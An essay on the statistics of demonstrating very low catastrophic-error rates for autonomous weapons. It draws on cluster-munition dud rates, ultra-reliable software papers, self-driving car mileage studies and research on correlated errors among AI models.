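US law sets a similar limit for exports. It bars the transfer of cluster munitions or their technology unless at most 1% of the bomblets remain unexploded across the intended range of operational environments. According to *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014), Pentagon guidance asks for tests that establish this with "reasonable confidence". Like "sufficient confidence" in Directive 3000.09, the phrase does not specify a percentage. A programme that took it to mean 90% would need 230 bomblets in a row to explode, or 299 at 95%.

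An armed force can test 230 bomblets because they are small, it has huge numbers of them, and duds are easy to find on a test range. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 23,025 trials at the same 90% confidence. Even the 230 trials are weaker evidence than they appear, since a single munition may carry that many bomblets, and those from the same shell share its spin and landing ground, so their results are not fully independent.

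Combat results suggest that such a demonstration can also be badly misleading. Makers and some governments claimed a dud rate below 1% for the M85, an artillery bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that many regarded as the best available. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) surveyed places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, they found dud rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

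Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the true failure rate on the test range had been 10%, the probability of 230 successes in a row would have been about one in 33 billion. King and colleagues blame the test conditions. Tests typically used hard ground, which helps the impact fuze work, so the self-destruct mechanism got very little testing. In use, gunners also fire with different charges, and a stronger charge spins the bomblets faster and produces more duds.

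The field figures warrant some caution. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, published the study, and Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was leading talks on a ban. Two years earlier, the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability* (2005) had criticized outside estimates of combat dud rates in general for "questionable methodologies". But the Board also found that the Pentagon itself had no systematic method for measuring failure rates in combat. King and colleagues also left out cases in which a whole container failed to open properly, and including them would have raised their figures. Even if the true rate was half what they found, it would still be about five times the limit.

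Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release* calculates that even at the 1% limit on the dud rate, the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 would together have left roughly 40,000 duds.

### Prior belief as imaginary trials

The calculation so far uses only the test results. Engineers usually also know something about a weapon before they test it, such as how well an earlier version performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. They first describe their beliefs as a probability distribution over possible error rates, called a prior, and then update it with the test results.

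A convenient prior for this problem is the Beta(1, *b*) distribution, under which the probability that the error rate exceeds *p* is (1 − *p*)^*b*. After *n* trials without an error, that probability becomes (1 − *p*)^(*b* + *n*). This is the zero-failure formula with *b* added to the number of trials, so the prior has the same effect as *b* imaginary error-free trials.

Suppose a programme has run 1,000 real trials without an error and wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 10,000. It needs 29,956 error-free trials in total, so the prior has to supply the equivalent of about 29,000. An engineer with that prior was 94.5% sure before the tests, and the 1,000 trials raised that to 95%. An engineer who started with *b* = 1, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, would be only about 9.5% sure after the same tests.

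Error-free trials can provide stronger evidence under other priors. Suppose engineers are certain that the weapon is either nearly perfect or has a fault that makes it err once in 100 engagements, and consider the two equally likely. A thousand error-free trials would practically rule out the fault. If the suspected fault instead causes one error in 1,000 engagements, the probability that the weapon has it falls from 50% to about 27%. If it causes two errors in 10,000, which is twice the limit of one in 10,000, the probability only falls to about 45%. A thousand error-free trials are therefore weak evidence against the faults that matter most for this limit.

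Roltsch compares several Bayesian methods with the classical test and reports that they can shorten testing by 40% to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would leave a programme with about 12,000 trials to run for a limit of one in 10,000. The bigger difficulty is agreeing on the prior, since a maker has an interest in an optimistic one. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems requires the buyer and the contractor to agree on it before the tests start. Researchers have also developed "conservative" Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

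Whoever sets a prior equivalent to 29,000 trials should be able to explain where that number came from. A long record with a nearly identical weapon in similar conditions might justify a good part of it, but a general feeling that the contractor follows good practice would not.

### The founding papers on ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced this problem in civil aviation, which required some safety-critical equipment to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Two papers from 1993 are still the usual starting points for work on it.

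*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

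Butler and Finelli also examine ways around the problem, such as fixing bugs as they are found, tracking how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

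Another way to reduce the number of trials is to combine several less reliable parts. The British manual recommends this for hardware. A system that fails only when two separate paths are both down can fail about every 100,000 hours even if each path fails about every 475 hours, which testers can easily measure. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for physical breakdowns in well-separated components, but not for software, because programmers working separately can make the same mistake. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. To prove that such shared failures are rare enough, testers would need about as many trials as they were trying to avoid.

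Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 16 days. An autonomous weapon doesn't qualify, even though it may make few decisions to attack, because it processes sensor data continuously between those decisions and a live engagement takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

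Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, wrote the other paper. When they looked back on it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still held that testing, design analysis and good engineering practice, even combined, often fall several orders of magnitude short of such requirements.

The best-known result of this work is that a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has only an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. This assumes that all failure rates seemed equally plausible before the first run. Under the same assumption, the probability that the system runs for any further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀.

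The same reasoning applies to engagements. A weapon that has completed 1,000 engagements without an error has about an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of completing the next 10,000. For a 95% chance of an error-free campaign of 1,000 engagements, it would need about 19,000 error-free trials first. The prior behind these figures is unrealistic, because engineers rarely think that a terrible system is as likely as a good one. Anyone who wants a more optimistic prediction from the same record has to justify a more favourable prior.

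People have drawn opposite lessons from these papers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some respected practitioners want to drop failure probabilities for software, because demanding them tempts people to delude themselves. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators are right to certify aircraft software based on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They want people to state explicitly how uncertain a claim is, and they point out that engineers have collected very little evidence on how well the recommended practices work.

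They also object to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and on the money available. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one case but probably not in every case.

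I think that is the right way to read the numbers for weapons too, and the price of a trial makes a huge difference.

If each trial expends a $500 drone, testing a limit of one in 1,000 would cost about $1.5 million, and testing a limit of one in a million would cost about $1.5 billion. If each trial expends a $100,000 missile, testing even a limit of one in 10,000 would cost about $3 billion. These totals use illustrative prices and exclude the cost of targets, ranges and staff.

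### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures hold only if the weapon stays the same throughout the trials and afterwards. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems requires a fixed build standard for this reason. If engineers fix a fault after trial 20,000, the earlier trials tested a different version of the weapon, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Most fixes probably make a weapon safer, but a software update can introduce a new error that the earlier trials could not have revealed.

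The error rate also has to stay constant while the weapon is running. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Roltsch recounts that a programming error made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. Testers who restarted the system before each trial could have run thousands of trials without seeing the fault.

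The trials must be independent, because the formula multiplies their probabilities, and testers must notice every error. Missed errors have become more of a concern now that cheaper computing lets testers simulate enormous numbers of trials. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the doubt then shifts to the software that runs the tests and to the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each result was correct. Nobody can review a million simulated engagements by hand, so the oracle is usually another program, which may have faults of its own.

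Finally, the trials must be a random sample from the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations that the weapon will meet in use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process generates test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use. The M85 tests seem not to have met this condition, and an enemy can make any profile out of date by changing tactics after the tests.

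Even with a perfect profile, the bound applies only to the average error rate over all situations. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) notes that analysts often judge military requirements by such averages because operational tests are too small to measure each scenario separately. Suppose 1% of a weapon's expected engagements take place in a crowded strait. About 300 of 29,956 trials drawn from that profile would be in the strait. If the weapon passed them all, its makers could claim an error rate below one in 10,000 overall, but only below about one in 100 in the strait. A commander who used the weapon only there would have to rely on the second figure.

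## The mileage argument for automated vehicles and how far it carries over

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same statistical problem a decade ago. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, far too few to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. They had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. Google's project has since become Waymo, whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, so it is now possible to see how well the original argument held up. The same arithmetic applies to weapons, but their developers lack most of the conditions that let Waymo collect its evidence.

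### RAND's three questions

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, calculated how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths and nearly 3 trillion miles driven. The study is easy to misquote because Kalra and Paddock asked three different questions, and for deaths the largest answer is about 40 times the smallest.

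| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% below the human rate (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

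The first row comes from the zero-failure formula, with miles in place of engagements. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and the formula applies only if there are no deaths in that time.

The second row is for estimating the death rate without assuming a perfect record. The estimate's precision depends on how many deaths testers observe. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, observing 96 deaths takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

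For the third row, suppose the human rate is *λ*₀ and the cars' true rate is *λ*₁. The number of miles needed is

*n* = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]²

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% power. If the cars are 20% safer, the answer is 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would kill about 99 people and human drivers about 124, and the test has to tell those two numbers apart. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for the same comparison. That figure gives the test only 50% power.

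Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, proving a small improvement takes far more miles than proving a large one. Showing that cars are 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. For cars with half the human death rate, an exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles.

These figures are based on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed, which makes the test look easier than it is. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat the benchmark when testing began might not beat it by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended other methods such as simulation, along with pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

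### Using injuries and crashes as proxies

One reply is to count events more common than deaths. In RAND's table, a failure-free demonstration takes 275 million miles for deaths but only 3.9 million for injuries. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes the same point about low-severity collisions. Waymo had by then driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of such collisions.

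Few injuries imply few deaths only if the ratio of deaths to injuries is known, and a ratio measured on human drivers may not hold for a machine. In those 6.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had no crashes, real or simulated, in which a single vehicle left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over. Such crashes account for 27% of US road deaths. The cars evidently crashed in different ways from human drivers, so there was no reason to expect the same share of their crashes to be fatal.

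The ratio could also shift in the dangerous direction. A car might avoid nearly every minor collision and still have a rare software fault that sends it into a crowd at speed. Waymo acknowledges a version of this problem when it explains why it counts serious injuries and deaths together. If a technology caused deaths but very few serious injuries, analysts who counted only the injuries would greatly overestimate its safety.

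### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another reply is to add what engineers already know from design reviews, verification and simulation. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for this, and when the test record contains few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask assessors for only three numbers:

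- an engineering goal, *ε*, such as a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate
- the confidence, *θ*, that the car already met this goal before road testing
- a floor below which no car's death rate could go, because tyres burst however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit those three numbers. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car given the test results.

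If nobody has died, that prior is easy to find. It places probability *θ* exactly at the goal, which is the worst rate that still meets it. It places the remaining probability just above the acceptable limit, *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car's rate is within the limit is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

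Take the human death rate as the limit and one-hundredth of it as the goal. If assessors were 90% confident beforehand that the car met the goal, they reach 95% confidence in the limit after about 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If they were only 50% confident, they need about 273 million, so the prior evidence has saved them almost nothing. At 10% they need about 476 million. (This 95% is a probability that the car is acceptable, given the prior, so it is not the same kind of 95% as RAND's.)

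*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier conference version, derives how many more death-free miles a claim needs after one death. Under the least favourable prior, a good car is now as good as the floor allows. A death in such a car would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that this car is a bad one. With a floor of one death per 10^15 miles, which Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, the total mileage required in the 90% example rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The classical method would require about 435 million. Assessors who can't justify a higher floor may therefore need far more miles under the conservative method than under the classical one it was supposed to relax.

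Like the zero-failure formula, the basic method assumes a constant chance of failure, independent miles and a fixed version of the car in unchanging conditions. Zhao and colleagues regard these assumptions as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. They also extend the method to cars that change or move to a new environment, provided assessors can say something about how the old and new failure rates relate.

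The method also works for weapons. Suppose the limit is one catastrophic error in 10,000 engagements, the goal is one in a million, and assessors are 90% confident beforehand that the weapon meets the goal. The number of error-free trials needed for 95% confidence then falls from 29,956 to about 7,500. But the 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems which, having passed similar checks, turned out after extensive operation to be free of safety faults. Autonomous weapons have very little operating history of this kind, and Patriot's 2003 campaign in Iraq added only 11 engagements.

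### What 271 million driverless miles have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

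| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Human drivers would have had about 58 of the crashes in the top row over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles in 2025, using the same methods.

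Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read hundreds of incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt.

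IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

For fatal crashes, however, Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in its cities to detect a significant difference, and it does not report them separately. Its total mileage happens to be very close to RAND's 275 million, but the two measure different things. RAND counted people killed on all US roads, while Waymo counts how often one of its vehicles is in a crash on city streets. By Waymo's measure, human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is twice RAND's benchmark, so showing that a vehicle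 beats it would take only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Over 271 million miles, the human average would be about six, and Waymo's count would be significantly lower only if it were zero or one. The benchmark is rough for the newer miles, which have a different mix of cities, but it shows how much the conclusion about deaths can depend on one or two crashes, even after 271 million miles.

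As with Patriot, using the wrong unit can mislead. According to Waymo, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The human rate is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would overstate Waymo's relative risk by a factor of about 1.8.

The results also allow a check on the proxy argument. Human drivers had about one serious-injury crash for every 18 injury crashes, whereas Waymo had one for about every 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious-injury crashes, but there were three. The proxy therefore overestimated serious-injury crashes by a factor of about three. I would not assume that it would also overestimate them for a different machine.

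Almost none of this evidence existed when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It drove about 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to decide whether a version is ready for release, and then uses crash data as a check afterwards. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that nobody could drive enough miles before release, and Waymo's gradual expansion resembled the pilot studies they recommended.

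The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record by version would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but the pooled record is less informative about the version on the road today.

### What weapons have instead

RAND could ask its third question only because the United States counts both road deaths and miles driven. Nobody has a comparable error rate for soldiers making the same targeting decisions as a weapon, and without one, testers can't work out how many engagements the comparison would require. Suppose soldiers make a catastrophic error in one engagement in 10,000. To show that a weapon is 20% better, with RAND's confidence and power, testers would need about 1.2 million engagements, which is more than they could conceivably run. If soldiers err once in 100 engagements, about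 12,400 would be enough, and a test of that size would be expensive but conceivable.

Autonomous weapons also accumulate far less exposure than automated vehicles. Waymo's robotaxis now drive millions of miles a week, earning fares while they add to the operating record. Weapon engagements are rare and expensive, and outside a test range they happen only in combat.

A weapon's closest equivalent to everyday mileage is probably monitoring without firing. An air defence battery near a busy airport could track thousands of airliners a week, and each one would test whether the system mislabels civilian aircraft as threats. A long record of correct labels would be real evidence, but only about routine peacetime traffic, without incoming missiles or radar jamming. Peacetime monitoring provides even less evidence about a loitering munition that hunts enemy radars, since the radars it would meet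 in war may stay switched off until then.

False labels would be the weapon's equivalent of minor crashes, but they are a worse proxy for shootdowns than minor crashes are for serious ones. The share of false labels that lead to a shootdown depends on the firing mode, the crew and the current orders. In 2003 the standby order to Patriot batteries changed that share in mid-campaign, and the misunderstood order of 2 April changed it back, so a figure measured in March would have been wrong in April.

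Few people on the roads want an automated car to fail. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as an exception, but even dangerous drivers don't typically study a car's software to find ways to make it crash. This is one reason a car's performance over past miles is a decent guide to its performance over future miles. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% lower for Google's cars and 55% lower for Waymo's, not far from their own 68%. An enemy has a strong incentive to make an autonomous weapon fail more often than its past record suggests, and can start once the weapon is in use.

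Even without an enemy, results from one place don't reliably carry over to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin. The Austin figure came from only two crashes, and Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. Until those data were available, anyone assessing the cars in Austin had to rely on results from other cities or on almost no local data. An army that takes a weapon to a new theatre would be in the same position, with less time to wait for better data.

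Public records are the other great advantage of the vehicle case. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and police learn of almost every death on an American road. Teoh and colleagues still had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and nearly all the descriptions had redactions. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage and Waymo's rivals release little or none. A company with a bad record has little incentive to publish its mileage. One of Waymo's rivals was Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

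For weapons, the military force that uses them usually holds both the list of incidents and the count of engagements, and it can classify both. The repository in the Senate's draft defence bill would help only with the list of incidents, so someone would also have to release the count of engagements, at least to auditors with clearance.

### The peacetime problem

Waymo's cars built their record in ordinary service, on the same streets where they would keep operating. An autonomous weapon can't build an operational record before a war, even if its makers run trials and exercises for years.

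The pace of deployment is also different. Even if Waymo's cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, their first 74,000 miles in Phoenix would have produced only about one injury crash on average. The company could examine each incident before adding more cars, and could have stopped. In a war, autonomous weapons may go from no engagements to thousands in a few days, and commanders who are losing will not want to pause for analysis.

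Suppose a force fights 1,000 autonomous engagements a day with a weapon that has a catastrophic error rate of one in 1,000, ten times the limit of one in 10,000. The weapon has a 63% chance of making at least one such error on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third. If observers notice the errors, they will soon know something is wrong. But the force would need 30 days to reach the 29,956 engagements that an error-free demonstration requires, and by then the weapon would have made about 30 catastrophic errors. A weapon at twice the limit would make about six in the same period, and it would be much harder to distinguish from an acceptable one during the war.

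A country could use the record of an ally that is already fighting with the same weapon, which is probably the best substitute for mileage that most armed forces will ever get. But that record would reflect another army's rules of engagement, different terrain, and an enemy who may have changed tactics since.

The argument for releasing automated cars early supports fielding weapons early and learning from use only if the weapon has first been shown to be at least slightly safer than the soldiers it replaces. Waymo cites a later RAND study that compared releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release could prevent more harm. A force that has measured neither its soldiers' error rate nor the weapon's cannot show that the weapon meets this condition.

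## When trials share software, scenes or missions

Suppose a programme sends ten drones on each of 1,000 missions and records 10,000 engagements without a catastrophic error. If those were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about one in 3,300. But the ten drones on a mission share the same weather, terrain, targets and software. If the first drone can tell a bus from a missile launcher, the other nine probably can too, so their successes add little information.

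Shared software alone is not a problem, because the failure-rate claim is about that software. If every drone ran the same code but met a new scene drawn at random from the operational profile, the trials would still be independent. They stop being independent when the same software meets the same scene repeatedly.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, because people in the same household tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect,

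1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. When errors are rare, *r* is very nearly the chance that a second drone errs, given that another drone on its mission has erred.

With ten drones per mission and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 10,000 engagements then count as about 1,800 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 3,300 to about one in 600. To support a bound of one in 10,000, the programme would need about 165,000 engagements over 16,500 missions, compared with 30,000 if engagements were independent.

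Adding drones to each mission provides little extra evidence. At this correlation, a mission with ten drones counts as 1.8 independent trials, and one with 100 drones counts as just under two. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of trials in a large group. If a cluster munition carries 230 bomblets whose results have a correlation of only 0.1, they count as about ten independent trials.

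For a failure-free record, the design effect is a cautious correction, because the same *r* can result from different patterns of failure. If errors always affect five or six of the ten drones at once, the 10,000 engagements are equivalent to about 1,800 independent trials. If half of all errors affect one drone alone and the other half occur when all ten fail together, the engagements are equivalent to about 5,500, because the errors are spread over more missions and a clean record is less likely to occur by luck.

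Testers also cannot measure *r* from a failure-free record, because they need errors to do so. They have to estimate it from less serious errors or from other systems.

### How alike repeated trials are

Some recent measurements suggest that *r* could be higher than 0.5. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six AI models three times each on the same 300 images in a path-following task. Agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If those values are used as *r*, three runs on one image are worth 1.0 to 1.3 independent trials.

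A flight of drones would see a scene from slightly different angles. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested a similar arrangement in a driving simulator by running one object detector on images from cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. If both views produce errors equally often, their figures for two cameras imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the errors. At that value, the 10,000 engagements would count as about 1,300 independent ones.

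These errors were common, affecting roughly one object in five. Errors that happen once in 10,000 engagements may be more alike than these or less alike, and finding out would take a very large number of trials.

### Doubts that more trials cannot remove

A single weapon's errors can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several causes in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system may enter a situation that its software handles badly and stay there for a while, or a first failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next one more likely.

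Independence is more plausible when demands on the software are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, as Salako and Zhao note in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). A ship's gun that fires once a month comes closer to meeting these conditions than a drone attacking a column of trucks one by one. Testers can approximate these conditions by restarting the software and changing the scene before each trial, but restarts would have hidden the timing fault that made Patriot miss a Scud in 1991.

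Salako and Zhao let assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. Suppose assessors are 70% sure that the software has no faults, but see a 10% chance that the trials are positively correlated. Under the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, their confidence that the weapon meets its limit cannot exceed about 87.5%, however many trials they run without a failure. The weapon might miss its limit even though every trial had to turn out like the first, which could happen if every test scene was easy. To reach 95%, the assessors would have to put the chance of correlated trials below about 3.7%.

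Low failure rates are harder to demonstrate for weapons that rely on machine learning, because hardly anyone would expect them to be free of faults. Salako and Zhao find that, without that expectation, a long enough record of trials without failure reduces confidence. A few isolated errors can support more confidence than none, because they show that the trials do not all succeed or fail together. This is a worst-case analysis, and testers who can show that their scenes varied widely have good grounds for a less pessimistic prior.

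### Average rate and worst case in a fleet

Dependence weakens the evidence that tests provide about the error rate. It also affects whether errors in war occur singly or in clusters, even if the rate is exactly as claimed. The table illustrates this for a force that fights 1,000 engagements in a day with an error rate of one in 10,000.

| How the engagements are linked | Expected errors | Chance of any error | Errors if any occur |
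|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.1 | 9.5% | nearly always 1 |
| 100 missions, each with ten drones that fail together | 0.1 | 1% | nearly always 10 |
| All 1,000 fail together | 0.1 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The rows have the same average rate, so a commander cannot tell from that rate which row applies. Linked errors make a day without errors more likely, and a force could fight for years without any sign that it was in the bottom row.

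In 2018, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, warned that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes. This raises the possibility of "coherent failures (possibly simultaneous)" across a force (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, 2018). Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause makes many weapons fail together.

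The bottom row is an extreme case, because 1,000 weapons seldom face the same scene at once. But some causes affect a whole fleet, such as a faulty update or new markings on an ally's vehicles that the software classifies as hostile. An enemy who discovers a shared fault could also trigger it deliberately. The damage then depends on how many weapons fire before someone stops them.

A fleet-wide failure can affect every engagement on the same day, so evidence against it should be counted in days rather than engagements. To show with 95% confidence that such a failure happens on fewer than one day in 10,000, a force would need about 30,000 failure-free days, or 82 years. A one-day exercise with 30,000 engagements would count as only one of those days.

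According to Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, the case for accepting a system generally has to show that the worse an outcome is, the rarer it is. The table's figures meet that requirement, since losing 1,000 aircraft in the bottom row is about 950 times less likely than losing any aircraft in the top row. But a country can absorb the loss of one aircraft every ten days far more easily than the loss of its air force in an afternoon, so it is probably not enough for outcomes to become rarer in proportion to their harm. A safety claim should therefore give both the average rate and a second figure, such as the chance of more than ten errors in one day.

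### Whether different software or different people would fail together

A force could reduce the risk by fielding weapons with separately developed software. How much this helps depends on how different the versions are. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, errors had a correlation of about 0.7 between two detectors from the same family, and about 0.2 to 0.6 between detectors from different families. When five different detectors were used, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects. If their errors had been independent, and each had erred as often as the first detector did alone, all five would have been wrong on about 0.03%.

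Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medical images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, they trained five image classifiers to diagnose skin lesions, and all five misclassified the same 823 images. Chance alone would have produced between zero and three such images. The five classifiers shared training data and three came from one family of designs, so they were not very diverse. Two weapons makers who buy the same satellite imagery and start from the same public model could also build systems that share errors.

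Better software may not make failures more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

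Average correlations can also understate how often every system fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. Pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups with identical error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member fails. A commander who knows only that *r* is 0.5 therefore cannot tell whether to expect six drones to fail together or all ten.

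People's errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the design effect to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while panels of people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favors people because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a majority of those annotators could never be wrong about the same pair.

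None of these studies tested soldiers, who share training, orders and maps. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the same software. Some scenes are also hard for everyone. When Cino and colleagues showed experienced dermatologists a sample of the images that all five classifiers had misclassified, the dermatologists' accuracy was 30%, compared with 66% on images that all five had classified correctly. A force of differently trained people would probably be less prone to simultaneous failure than a fleet running one version of the software, but its errors would still be far from independent.

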